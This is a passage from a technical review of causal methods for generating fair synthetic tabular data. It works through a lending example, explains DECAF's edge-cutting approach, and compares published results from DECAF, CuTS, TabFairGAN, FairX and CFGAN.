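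Conditional fairness has the same problem, because its published rule covers only edges that touch Y. The rule is normally enough. If a column connected to A shares a child with Y, the child is also connected to A, so the rule removes the edge from Y to the child, and the column drops out of Y's Markov boundary. But if the child counts as explanatory, the rule keeps that edge and the column stays in the boundary. The publisher then also needs to remove the extra edge specified by the unawareness rule. This should be rare, because few people would accept a consequence of the decision as a reason for it.

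The bank's own file has no shared children, so cutting the arrow from A to Y is enough. The generator for Y receives a surrogate value instead of the applicant's A. The surrogate is drawn from the marginal distribution of A, so it equals 1 with probability 0.5 regardless of the rest of the row. The approval chance becomes 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B. Cutting the other two arrows as well changed neither the score nor the gap of 0.20.

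### Cuts for conditional fairness and demographic parity

With qualification as the explanatory variable, the publisher goes through the boundary of Y column by column. A is plainly connected to itself, so A → Y has to go. Postcode depends on A even among equally qualified people, so B → Y has to go too. Qualification is explanatory and stays. The surrogate for postcode is also 1 half the time, which gives

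0.1 + 0.4R + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.4R

The groups average 0.54 and 0.46. The overall gap is 0.08, and equally qualified applicants get the same score whatever their group.

Demographic parity does not hold any variable fixed. Because A affects both postcode and qualification, the publisher removes all three arrows into Y, from A, postcode and qualification. Replacing qualification with a surrogate as well gives everyone a 0.5 chance of approval, which eliminates the gap between groups but leaves the score with no predictive value.

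The AUC for predicting the officers' decisions about real applicants falls from 0.83 with no edges removed to 0.81 under fairness through unawareness, 0.73 under conditional fairness and 0.50 under demographic parity. Some of the early loss is desirable because it comes from no longer predicting the officers' prejudice. The drop from conditional fairness to demographic parity is harder to justify because it comes from discarding information about applicants' qualifications.

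Demographic parity does not require such a loss. The table with the term −0.2A also gives both groups the same average score, and its AUC is 0.73. It keeps qualification and postcode and uses A to offset the groups' different averages. Edge removal cannot produce that table, because a cut can take a column out of use but cannot make one column compensate for another. In an earlier result on Adult, Golob and colleagues trained classifiers on tables from their causal diffusion generators, and these classifiers did no better than guessing after the demographic parity cuts. The same limitation probably explains that result. Their Adult graph required an average of 8.75 cuts for demographic parity, 4.00 for conditional fairness and 0.75 for fairness through unawareness. On COMPAS the averages were 3.33, 1.67 and 1.33, respectively.

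Demographic parity also affects columns that come after the outcome. Suppose the bank's file includes an interest rate that depends on approval and loan size, and loan size is unrelated to A. In the real data, the interest rate is connected to A because approval is, so the publisher has to cut the arrow from approval to the interest rate. This removes the interest rate from the boundary, and also loan size unless it affects approval directly. If it does, that arrow can stay, and a fair model can learn from loan size.

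### When an explanatory variable is a collider

Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Material for "DECAF"*, rank the fairness notions by their typical strictness and note that the rank of conditional fairness depends on the choice of explanatory variables. Accepting more explanatory variables does not always mean removing fewer edges, partly because of colliders.

The bank's file now has another column, S, for whether the applicant has savings. Half of each group has savings, so S is independent of A. Savings help people qualify. The chance of being qualified is now 0.2 + 0.4S + 0.2A, so the groups' overall rates are still 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose savings also raise the chance of approval directly.

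Under demographic parity, the arrow from savings (S) to approval can stay. In the evaluation graph, the only path from A to S that avoids Y is A → R ← S, which runs through qualification (R). R is a collider, so it blocks this path.

Conditional fairness holds qualification fixed, which opens that path. Among qualified applicants, 75% of those with A = 0 have savings, compared with 67% of those with A = 1. Among unqualified applicants, the figures are 33% and 25%. Applicants with A = 0 are less likely to qualify, so those who do are more likely to have had savings to help them. A model that gives a higher score for savings would therefore score applicants with A = 0 higher on average than equally qualified applicants with A = 1. If savings added 0.2 to the score, the difference would be about 0.02. Conditional fairness forbids this difference even though it favours the disadvantaged group.

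Demographic parity therefore keeps savings and drops qualification, while conditional fairness does the reverse. The bank can keep both by declaring savings explanatory too, but whether they are is a judgement about lending, and wanting to avoid removing an edge is a poor reason to declare them so.

A cautious publisher could cut every arrow into Y from a non-explanatory column. In a table where Y has no children, the boundary then contains only explanatory variables, so the graphical condition holds whatever the evaluation graph looks like. This is also the test for justifiable fairness that Salimi and colleagues proved. Cutting all these arrows lowers accuracy unnecessarily when a non-explanatory column is harmless.

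On the Adult dataset, van Breugel and colleagues predict income and protect sex. For fairness through unawareness, they remove one edge, from sex to income. For demographic parity, they remove seven, adding those to income from marital status, relationship, education, occupation, working hours and class of employer. For conditional fairness, they accept education, occupation, working hours and class of employer as explanatory, so they remove only the three edges from sex, marital status and relationship. They keep the edge from race to income in every version because they protect only sex. A model trained on data that satisfies demographic parity between men and women can therefore still learn to use race.

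The three cuts for conditional fairness follow the directed paths out of sex and may not satisfy the graphical condition. For example, if race or age also affects occupation, occupation is a collider between sex and that variable. Holding occupation fixed connects the two, so the condition would also require a cut between that variable and income. The resulting unfairness could be as slight as in the savings example, but the proof would no longer apply to the table.

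### Notions that count only directed paths

Several of the causal definitions from earlier cover only influence that travels from A to the outcome along the arrows, not other kinds of association. Van Breugel and colleagues show that DECAF can target these too, usually by removing fewer edges. The table lists all seven compatible notions. In the bank example, qualification is the explanatory variable and postcode is the proxy.

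| Notion | Edges to remove | Cuts at the bank | Score | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Any edge between A and Y; for each shared child, its arrow from A or from Y | A → Y | 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Conditional fairness | Edges between Y and boundary columns connected to A given the explanatory variables | A → Y, B → Y | 0.3 + 0.4R | 0.08 | 0.73 |
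| Demographic parity | Edges between Y and boundary columns connected to A | All three | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No direct discrimination | A → Y | A → Y | 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| No indirect discrimination | The last arrow of every directed path from A to Y | All three | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No proxy discrimination | The last arrow of every directed path from A to Y through a proxy | B → Y | 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2A | 0.28 | 0.81 |
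| No unresolved discrimination | The last arrow of every directed path from A to Y that avoids the explanatory variables | A → Y, B → Y | 0.3 + 0.4R | 0.08 | 0.73 |

In the bank example, three of the path-based notions require removing the same edges as the three independence-based ones, because nothing in the bank's graph causes A. Every path from A therefore starts with an arrow pointing away from A. If such a path later changes direction, it contains a collider, which blocks the path when nothing is held fixed. The only open paths are then the directed ones, so blocking them is the same as making the columns independent of A.

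Path-based notions and demographic parity can require different cuts when A shares a cause with another column. Suppose A is religion, and an applicant's country of birth affects both religion and whether they have a local credit record. Half the applicants come from each of two countries. Among those from the first, 80% have A = 1 and 80% have a credit record; among those from the second, both figures are 20%. Religion does not affect the record, and the chance of approval is 0.7 with a record and 0.3 without one. No directed path leads from religion to approval, so none of the path-based notions requires a cut. But 68% of applicants with A = 1 have a record, compared with 32% of the others, so their approval rates differ by 0.144. Demographic parity therefore requires the publisher to cut the arrow from credit record to approval.

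Kilbertus and colleagues also note that, with no resolving variables, their definition, the absence of unresolved discrimination, is a causal analogue of demographic parity, but A and the prediction can still be dependent. They regard this as an advantage because the definition captures the idea that the protected attribute should not affect the prediction. A lender accused of religious discrimination could reasonably rely on this definition, while a regulator worried about which communities get credit would want the stricter notion, demographic parity.

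The two approaches also differ on savings. No directed path leads from A to savings, so the rule against unresolved discrimination allows the arrow from savings to approval, while conditional fairness requires removing it. Golob and colleagues define all three of their cuts by paths, so their version of conditional fairness is looser than the one in the proof above.

The path-based rules cut only arrows into Y, so they constrain the recorded outcome more reliably than they constrain the trained model. In the example of the second bank application, cutting A → Y removes direct discrimination from the outcome column, but the best predictor still uses A because A and Y share a child. The rules work best for tables in which the outcome comes last. In those tables, removing the last arrow of every directed path from A to Y also makes the best predictor counterfactually fair, because it then uses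 only columns that A does not affect.

Papers also define indirect discrimination differently. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) counts a path as indirect discrimination only if it passes through an attribute that the decision-maker cannot justify using, such as postcode. At the bank, the effect of 0.12 through postcode is indirect discrimination by this definition, and the effect of 0.08 through qualification is explainable. The DECAF table's rule against indirect discrimination removes both, along with the direct effect. A publisher who wants the original definition should cut only B → Y, which the table lists under proxy discrimination.

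Cutting the last arrow on an unfair path can also remove legitimate influence. If qualified people tend to move to favoured areas, the arrow from postcode to approval carries both A's unfair influence on postcode and a legitimate influence that runs through qualification. Measuring the paths separately is not always possible. Suppose income affects approval both directly, which is acceptable, and through postcode, which is not. Zhang and colleagues explain that we cannot then estimate the size of the unfair effect from real records, because income lies on both kinds of path.

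Each notion in the table is also all or nothing, while the law often allows some disparity. Zhang and colleagues let the user set a threshold, and they read British sex discrimination legislation of 1975 as setting it at 5 percentage points. Van Breugel and colleagues mention the US 80% rule, under which a practice has a disparate impact if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80% of the other's. The bank's score would pass this rule under conditional fairness, where the ratio is 0.46 to 0.54, or 85%, but fail it under fairness through unawareness, where the ratio is 67%. A bank that only had to meet the 80% rule would have no reason to make the additional cut for demographic parity.

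### Why equalised odds and calibration are missing

Van Breugel and colleagues exclude equality of opportunity and calibration (another name for predictive parity) because both rely on the final prediction. The same reasoning applies to equalised odds.

Once the boundary columns are independent of A, any function of them satisfies demographic parity (also called statistical parity), so the publisher does not need to know which function a user will learn. Equalised odds and calibration compare the prediction with the real outcome, so whether they hold generally depends on the function. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) focuses on demographic parity for a similar reason: a generator can control it directly, without feedback from the models that people train on the data.

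Calibration with respect to the recorded outcome doesn't require removing any edges. A model that learns the true approval probabilities from an accurate copy of the bank's file is already calibrated, because in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 were approved. Removing edges breaks calibration. For example, the score 0.3 + 0.4R gives every qualified applicant 0.7, but the officers approved 86% of those with A = 1 and 54% of those with A = 0.

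Removing edges can achieve equalised odds in some graphs. The four-step proof still works if the real outcome replaces the explanatory variables. The boundary may then contain only columns that the outcome separates from A. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes a medical example in which a dataset includes only people who had laboratory tests, and both illness and higher socioeconomic status make testing more likely. Selection therefore creates an association between status and illness. Any part of the test results that status does not affect is connected to status only through the illness, so a model that uses only that part satisfies equalised odds.

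Anthis and Veitch prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalised odds in this setting. It is instead equivalent to demographic parity if the bias comes from errors in recording the outcome, and to calibration if the bias comes from selection on the predictors. All three results assume that A has no causes in the graph and that its association with the outcome is purely spurious. When these assumptions hold, cuts that achieve counterfactual fairness would also achieve the matching notion. The bank's officers use A directly, so the results do not apply to the bank's file. A is connected to both qualification and postcode by routes that bypass the decision, and the cuts for equalised odds would remove all three arrows into Y. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies equalised odds but is useless for prediction.

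The limit belongs to edge removal, however, and not to synthetic data as such. A publisher could take a predictor that already satisfies equalised odds on real people, replace the outcome column with its outputs, and publish the result. The best model trained on that table would reproduce the predictor and inherit its fairness. This is an inference from the definition of distributional fairness, but the bank's numbers confirm that it can work. Suppose the bank draws new outcomes with the approval chance

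0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B − 0.115A

Among the real applicants, this score averages 0.55 in both groups for those the officers approved and 0.34 in both for those they refused. If a lender approves each applicant with probability equal to the score, the error rates are the same in both groups. The score has an AUC of 0.79. Removing any set of edges could not produce this score, because it uses A to compensate for differences in the other columns.

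Two published methods also reach equalised odds by adjusting the training data. The first, *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019), reweights the training examples without changing their values. It assumes that the recorded outcomes are as close to the true ones as the recorder's bias allowed. If so, training on suitably weighted examples is equivalent to training on the true outcomes for a slightly different mix of people. A publisher could apply the weights by sampling rows in proportion to them. Unlike the relabelled bank table, this method aims at fairness with respect to the true outcome, but its guarantee depends on an assumption that cannot be checked from the data.

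Vero, Balunović and Vechev (2023), in *CuTS*, supply the missing feedback directly. While adjusting their generator, they repeatedly train a classifier on its synthetic data, measure the classifier's unfairness on reference data, and change the generator to reduce it. On Adult, they measured the larger of the two differences between men's and women's error rates:

| Training data | Accuracy | Equalised odds difference |
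|---|---|---|
| Real data | 85.4% | 0.08 |
| CuTS, adjusted for equalised odds | 84.5% | 0.03 |
| TabFairGAN | 82.6% | 0.04 |
| DECAF, cuts for demographic parity | 66.8% | 0.07 |
| DECAF, cuts for conditional fairness | 67.1% | 0.08 |
| DECAF, cuts for fairness through unawareness | 69.0% | 0.14 |

DECAF was not designed for equalised odds, so its poor results here are unsurprising. Its accuracy is also lower than that of predicting the more common income for everyone, which would give 75% accuracy and an equalised-odds difference of 0. Vero and colleagues ran DECAF using a reproduction study's code, and its accuracy varied by about 7 percentage points between runs. The CuTS result is more informative because it shows that a synthetic table can improve equalised odds on real people while lowering accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

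Relabelling, unlike edge removal, requires users to be willing to use the protected attribute. If a lender trained on the bank's relabelled table but dropped A to avoid disparate treatment, the average scores of the applicants whom the officers approved would differ by about 0.08 between the groups. A lender who drops A from the table with edges cut for conditional fairness loses nothing, because the best predictor for that table doesn't use A.

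## How DECAF generates fair data, and how well it works

In the lending example, the bank knows the equation behind every column, so it can cut an edge by changing a formula. A real publisher usually has only the records and a proposed causal graph, so DECAF learns the equations from the records, using a small neural network for each column. To cut an edge, the publisher feeds one of these networks a surrogate value while generating the table.

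### One generator per column

An ordinary generative adversarial network for tables produces a whole row in one step. Whatever it has learned about the effect of sex on income is spread across all its weights, so there is no single connection to cut. van Breugel and colleagues divide the generator along the causal graph instead. Each column has its own generator Gᵢ, which has the same form as a structural equation:

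X̂ᵢ = Gᵢ(Pa(X̂ᵢ), Zᵢ)

The hats mark generated values, and Zᵢ is fresh random noise. DECAF generates the columns in causal order, so each column's parents come before it. For the bank's file, it would generate A from noise alone, then R and B, each from A and its own noise, and finally Y from A, R, B and a fourth noise value.

The generators take the synthetic applicant's characteristics as input, not a real person's, so errors can spread from earlier generators to later ones. If the first generator gave 60% of applicants A = 1 instead of 50%, even a perfect postcode generator would put 56% of applicants in the favoured area instead of 50%.

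In van Breugel and colleagues' implementation, the column generators share two hidden layers, but each generator takes as input only its own column's parents and noise. Each hidden layer is very small for a neural network, with twice as many neurons as the table has columns, or about 20 for Adult. The running time grows in proportion to the number of columns. On a crime dataset with 128 columns and 1,288 causal edges, one pass through the data took about 35 seconds on an ordinary six-core processor. Generators for columns that do not depend on each other, such as qualification and postcode at the bank, could run in parallel.

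### Training against a discriminator

The generators learn from a discriminator, which receives complete rows and estimates the probability D(x) that a row x is real. In the standard objective for such networks, the discriminator is trained to maximise the average of

log D(real row) + log(1 − D(generated row))

and the generators are trained to minimise the average of −log D(generated row). The generators therefore improve by producing rows that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

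Suppose that early in training, the bank's generator for R ignores A and makes half of each group qualified. In the real file, 30% of all rows have A = 1 and R = 1, but only 25% of the generated rows do. The best possible discriminator gives such a row a probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.25) = 0.55 of being real. For rows with A = 1 and R = 0, the real share is 20% and the generated share is 25%, so the probability is 0.44. The generator can lower its loss by making more of the A = 1 group qualified. Once 60% of this group and 40% of the other are qualified, the best possible discriminator gives a probability of 0.5 for every combination of A and R.

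van Breugel and colleagues state a convergence theorem for this process. The distribution of the generated rows converges to that of the real data under three conditions:

- The real distribution is compatible with the known causal graph, meaning that it equals the product of each column's distribution given its parents.
- The generators and the discriminator have enough capacity to represent whatever functions they need.
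- At every training step, the discriminator reaches its optimum before the generators change.

For the bank, the product in the first condition is P(A) × P(R | A) × P(B | A) × P(Y | A, R, B). Each generator has enough capacity to match one of these factors, so together they can match the whole distribution. The rest of the proof comes from existing theory. Against an optimal discriminator, the generators' loss has its only minimum where the generated and real distributions match. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that training reaches this minimum because the losses are convex.

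Before any cuts, DECAF can generate an equally good table even if some arrows in the graph point the wrong way. If the bank drew an arrow from postcode to A instead of from A to postcode, the product would become P(B) × P(A | B) × P(R | A) × P(Y | A, R, B), which describes the same data. The direction can still matter when the publisher chooses the cuts. In the redrawn graph, no directed path leads from A through postcode to approval, so a rule based only on directed paths would leave redlining in place.

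The conditions are also hard to meet in practice. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that a network of limited size may be unable to represent a column's true distribution. With finite data, the generators may instead converge to the specific training records, which would also harm privacy. Their training only approximates the third condition, because it updates the discriminator ten times for each generator update. The convexity argument is also incomplete, because the losses are convex in the distributions but not in the network weights that training adjusts.

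### Cutting an edge while generating a row

After training, the publisher chooses a fairness notion and the matching edges to cut. Suppose the bank chooses conditional fairness, with qualification as the explanatory variable. It has to cut the arrows from A and postcode to approval. One row might then develop as follows:

1. The first three generators produce an applicant with A = 0, R = 1 and B = 0.
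2. DECAF draws a surrogate for A and another for postcode. Suppose they are 1 and 0.
3. The generator for Y receives the surrogates and the applicant's real R. The approval chance is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.70, where the applicant's own values would have given 0.50.
4. The noise value is 0.65, so the synthetic officers approve the loan. Without the cuts, they would have refused it.
5. The published row is A = 0, R = 1, B = 0, Y = 1.

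The row in the published table keeps the values from the first step, not the surrogates, so the synthetic population has the same mix of groups, qualifications and postcodes as before. The generators for R and B still used the applicant's real A, because the bank did not cut those edges. If the file had a later column that depended on approval, its generator would use the new outcome.

Cutting an edge does not change the trained networks, so the bank can generate one table for fairness through unawareness, another for conditional fairness and a third for demographic parity without retraining. A publisher and a regulator who disagree about which routes are fair can then compare the tables.

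But the convergence theorem covers only the table without cuts. Each generator is trained on the combinations of parent values that occur in the real data, and Golob and colleagues point out that a surrogate can create combinations that don't occur there. In Adult, for example, the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife". When DECAF cuts the edge from sex to income, a synthetic husband will sometimes get the surrogate "female", and the income generator has to extrapolate. The bank's data doesn't have this problem because each group contains all four combinations of qualification and postcode.

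### Drawing a surrogate or fixing it

In all their main experiments, van Breugel and colleagues draw surrogates from the parent's marginal distribution, as in the bank's earlier tables. Under fairness through unawareness, drawing the surrogate for A this way changes the decision in one row out of ten, with 10% of applicants with A = 0 gaining a loan and 10% of those with A = 1 losing one.

The alternative is to use the same value for everyone. With the surrogate fixed at 1, the generator for Y treats every applicant as a member of the advantaged group. Nobody loses a loan, and 20% of the group A = 0 gain one. A model trained on the table would give real applicants these average scores:

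| Surrogate for A | Learned score | Average, A = 1 | Average, A = 0 | Gap | Lower average as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the marginal | 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.3 + 0.4R + 0.2B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 71% |
| Fixed at 0 | 0.1 + 0.4R + 0.2B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% |

All three scores satisfy fairness through unawareness and rank applicants identically, so they have the same AUC. But a lender who approved each applicant with a probability equal to the score would approve 50%, 60% or 40% of all applicants, depending on the score used. The choice of score also affects the ratio used in the US 80% rule.

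The gap is the same in each row only because the bank's equation is a plain sum. Suppose instead that the officers reward qualifications more in the advantaged group, with an approval chance of

0.1 + 0.2R + 0.2B + 0.1A + 0.4RA

Being qualified adds 0.6 to the chance if A = 1 but only 0.2 if A = 0. After the cut, the remaining gap is 0.20 if the surrogate value of A is drawn from its marginal distribution, 0.24 if it is fixed at 1, and 0.16 if it is fixed at 0. Fixing it at 1, which treats everyone as advantaged, would widen the gap here because it gives the most weight to qualification, the column in which the groups differ.

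van Breugel and colleagues compared the two kinds of surrogate on a credit dataset in which they had denied loans at random to one ethnic group. Both kinds removed the direct effect of ethnicity equally well. But the marginal surrogate lowered precision, one of their measures of data quality, because it sometimes treated people as members of the penalised group and denied them loans for no reason. Recall and AUC showed a similar pattern, although the error bars overlapped.

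Van Breugel and colleagues conclude that a fixed value is better when the publisher knows which group suffered discrimination. They knew this in their experiment because they had added the discrimination themselves. In a real file, the officers may have favoured one group, penalised the other, or both. If they gave the group with A = 1 an undeserved advantage, fixing the surrogate at 1 would extend that advantage to everyone, and the table would show more approvals than an impartial officer would have granted.

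### Results on the Adult dataset

In their main experiment, van Breugel and colleagues trained each generator on Adult, trained a small neural network on the synthetic data, and used the network to predict the incomes of 2,000 held-out real people. They repeated this ten times. They took the graph from earlier work on discrimination and made the cuts described in the previous section.

They measured fairness in two ways. One was the parity gap between men and women. The other was the direct effect of sex, meaning how much a prediction changes when one switches a person's sex and leaves the other columns alone. The averages were:

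| Training data | AUC | Parity gap | Direct effect of sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.807 | 0.180 | 0.116 |
| WGAN-GP, a standard generator | 0.798 | 0.189 | 0.120 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| DECAF, sex deleted before training | 0.769 | 0.044 | 0 |
| DECAF, fairness through unawareness | 0.765 | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.039 | 0.003 |
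| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When no edges were cut from the causal graph, DECAF's synthetic data showed slightly more disparity than the original data. DECAF also had a lower AUC than the standard generator, so the causal structure alone did not improve the data.

Cutting the single edge from sex to income lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.054. This is consistent with the direct effect measured without cuts, which was 0.152, or about three quarters of the gap. Conditional fairness also cuts the edges from marital status and relationship, which reduced the gap slightly more with no measurable loss in AUC. It had about the same AUC as FairGAN and less than half the gap.

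Demographic parity reduced predictive performance much more. Its seven cuts leave only age, race and native country as possible causes of income in the synthetic table. A model trained on that table doesn't use a person's education or occupation, and presumably relies mostly on age. An AUC of 0.672 is fairly good for such a model, but few people would want to use the model to make a decision about an individual.

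On Adult, deleting sex from the start did at least as well as DECAF's unawareness cut on every measure in the table, and about as well as the cuts for conditional fairness. The differences between these three versions are within about one standard deviation of the repeated runs. This result does not support the argument by van Breugel and colleagues that deleting the protected attribute is a poor remedy because other columns then act as proxies for it. At the bank, deletion did leave a larger gap than cutting the edge, 0.275 compared with 0.20. The Adult experiment therefore shows that DECAF can produce fairer data, but not that a publisher of Adult would need to cut edges to get it.

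The experiment also did not test conditional fairness by its own definition, which would have required comparing men and women with the same education, occupation, working hours and class of employer. The overall gap is a poor substitute for that comparison. At the bank, the scores 0.3 + 0.4R and 0.43 + 0.133B both have a gap of 0.08. The first gives equally qualified applicants the same score regardless of group, but the second uses only postcode, so equally qualified applicants from the two groups still differ by 0.08 on average. A gap of 0.039 on Adult could likewise come from differences in education and occupation that the definition permits, or from differences it forbids.

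A small gap can also be a sign of bad data. The simplest generator in the comparison, a basic adversarial network with no fairness mechanism, had a gap of 0.089, half that of the original data. But a model trained on its output had an AUC of only 0.567, so it had learned little about income. To rule out this explanation for DECAF, any test has to consider the gap and the AUC together.

### Results on the Credit Approval dataset

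Nobody knows what incomes in the Adult dataset would have been without discrimination, so van Breugel and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they controlled the bias. They used the Credit Approval dataset, which has anonymised values and, in their version, 379 applicants and 15 columns. In one ethnic group, they changed approvals to refusals with a set probability. They obtained the causal graph with Fast Greedy Equivalence Search, an algorithm that looks for the graph that best fits the data. They constrained the search so that nothing in the table could cause age or ethnicity.

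They trained the generators on the altered data but measured AUC against the original approvals. The averages over ten runs were:

| Training data | AUC | Parity gap | Direct effect of ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-GAN, a generator designed for privacy | 0.708 | 0.506 | 0.429 |
| ADS-GAN, ethnicity deleted before training | 0.827 | 0.413 | 0 |
| FairGAN | 0.680 | 0.510 | 0.474 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.713 | 0.511 | 0.432 |
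| DECAF, fairness through unawareness | 0.877 | 0.099 | 0.014 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.875 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

Here, removing the bias raised the AUC, whereas on Adult it lowered it. The difference arises because the models here were tested on the original approvals, which do not contain the added refusals. Those refusals had nothing to do with creditworthiness, so a model that has learned to refuse the penalised group ranks its good applicants too low, a mistake that a fair model avoids. The refusals also leave fewer approved members of the group from which to learn what a good applicant looks like.

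The same thing happens in the bank example. Suppose impartial officers would have treated everyone as they treat the group A = 1, with an approval chance of 0.3 + 0.4R + 0.2B. The actual officers' score predicts these impartial decisions with an AUC of 0.76, and the score from the table with the edge from A to approval cut predicts them with an AUC of 0.77. The same cut lowers the AUC for predicting the officers' real decisions from 0.83 to 0.81. Some of the accuracy that fair data appears to lose on Adult may therefore be accuracy at reproducing discrimination, but we can't measure how much from the dataset.

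Deleting ethnicity was much less effective here than deleting sex was on Adult. It raised ADS-GAN's AUC considerably but left a gap of 0.413, about four times as large as the gap after DECAF's unawareness cut. This is better evidence than the Adult result for cutting an edge instead of deleting a column, although it compares two different generators.

Moving from unawareness to demographic parity removed most of the remaining gap and barely lowered AUC. The columns connected to ethnicity in the discovered graph presumably added little information about who deserved credit. Conditional fairness required the same cuts as demographic parity on this dataset, so the experiment could not test conditional fairness separately either.

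The set-up was close to ideal for DECAF because all the added bias ran along one known edge, and the researchers knew which group it affected. The estimates are also rough, since there were only 379 applicants and the gap without cuts had a standard deviation of 0.130 across runs. The experiment is good evidence that a surrogate removes a direct effect when the publisher knows where that effect is. Van Breugel and colleagues separately tested how errors in the graph affect the results.

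### The 2022 replication

Other researchers had trouble reproducing these results. In *Replication Study of DECAF* (2022), Wang, Verhagen and colleagues started from the published code, which was incomplete, and had to rewrite or add large parts of it. On Adult, they reproduced most of the data utility results. Their fairness results generally agreed with the original ones, but they considered the numbers impossible to compare in absolute or relative terms.

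Wang and colleagues failed to reproduce the Credit Approval experiment. They had changed its set-up considerably, so the failure doesn't show that the original figures were wrong. But the clearest result in favour of DECAF, a gap falling from 0.511 to 0.011 while AUC rises, lacks independent confirmation. They also found that the DECAF paper allowed several readings of both the method and the concepts behind it, which made them less sure of their own version. They still thought methods of this kind had great potential.

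This was the code behind DECAF's poor equalised odds results in the tests on Adult by Vero and colleagues. They also measured the parity gap, after training a stronger classifier, XGBoost, on each synthetic dataset:

| Training data | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 85.4% | 0.18 |
| DECAF, cuts for demographic parity | 66.8% | 0.08 |
| TabFairGAN | 79.8% | 0.02 |
| CuTS | 82.1% | 0.01 |

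DECAF came last on both measures. Its gap had a standard deviation of 0.07, nearly as large as the gap itself. Van Breugel and colleagues had reported a gap of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The classifiers and the code both differed, so it is unclear which caused the discrepancy. Either way, a publisher who used this code would have got worse data than from TabFairGAN, which needs no causal graph.

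### FairX and other comparisons

In *FairX*, Sikder, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues (2024) included both DECAF and TabFairGAN in a software tool for comparing fair models. They reported fairness as a ratio, where 1 means that both groups receive favourable predictions equally often. They also measured fidelity (how realistic the synthetic rows are) and diversity (how much of the variety in the real data those rows cover), and higher values are better on both.

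| Dataset and protected attribute | Training data | Parity ratio | AUC | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Original | 0.32 | 0.80 | – | – |
| | TabFairGAN | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| | DECAF | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Adult, race | Original | 0.19 | 0.80 | – | – |
| | TabFairGAN | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| | DECAF | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS, sex | Original | 0.37 | 0.65 | – | – |
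| | TabFairGAN | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| | DECAF | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| COMPAS, race | Original | 0.54 | 0.65 | – | – |
| | TabFairGAN | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| | DECAF | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

Sikder and colleagues conclude that TabFairGAN produces better data, and the results in the table support this. DECAF has the better parity ratio in three of the four comparisons, including an almost perfect 0.99 for race on COMPAS. But its AUC on COMPAS is 0.45, which is worse than guessing. A model that has learned nothing useful about reoffending is unlikely to treat the groups differently, so the high ratio can't be credited to the causal method. The result for race on Adult is more favourable to DECAF, because its AUC of 0.69 is well above chance and TabFairGAN made the disparity worse than in the original data.

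However, these figures may not describe DECAF as van Breugel and colleagues designed it. Sikder and colleagues used the version in synthcity, a software library from the same laboratory as DECAF. According to synthcity's documentation, this version by default learns the causal graph from the data and allows each column at most four parents. In the graph that van Breugel and colleagues used for Adult, income has at least eight parents. The documented command for generating data also lists no setting for which edges to cut, though it accepts additional arguments. FairX may therefore have measured a version with a different graph and no cuts. If so, its results show that this software produced poor data with default settings, but they are little evidence about surrogate values.

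Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, tested DECAF and four other generators on three student datasets, which covered mathematics results at a Portuguese secondary school, pass rates at the Open University and the progress of US law students. Of the five, DECAF had the best balance of privacy and fairness, but its predictive accuracy was poor.

The poor accuracy may explain part of this good balance. As on COMPAS, a model that has learned little is unlikely to treat groups differently, and synthetic rows that only loosely resemble the real data reveal little about real people. Liu and colleagues say that privacy and fairness may rise together at the expense of accuracy.

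Most of these comparisons use the 2021 DECAF generator, so they test both whether cutting edges works and whether DECAF's networks learn the data well enough. Newer tests separate these questions by applying the same cuts to other generators. In the 2026 tests by Golob and colleagues, DECAF matched the Adult data poorly even without any cuts. Its distance from the real data, averaged over pairs of columns, was 0.597 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.103 for a generator that used the same kind of causal structure but had diffusion models instead of adversarial networks.

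## Removing causal edges in other kinds of generator

DECAF can cut an edge because each column has its own network, which takes only that column's causal parents as input. This approach doesn't require DECAF's particular networks. Other researchers have controlled the same causal paths in a generator with a fairness penalty, in private synthesizers that work from counts, and in diffusion models, and a few have tried language models.

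### CFGAN's two generators

*Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFGAN two years before DECAF. Like DECAF, CFGAN has one small network per column, connected according to the causal graph, but it uses two generators instead of cutting edges. The first imitates the real world. The second runs the same networks on the same noise, with the protected attribute set to 0 or 1 by intervention.

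There are also two discriminators. One is trained to distinguish the first generator's rows from real ones. The other receives only outcomes from the second generator and is trained to predict whether the intervention set the protected attribute to 0 or to 1. The user chooses how much weight the second discriminator has in training. The two generators share their networks, so training that makes the second one fairer also changes the first, whose rows the publisher releases.

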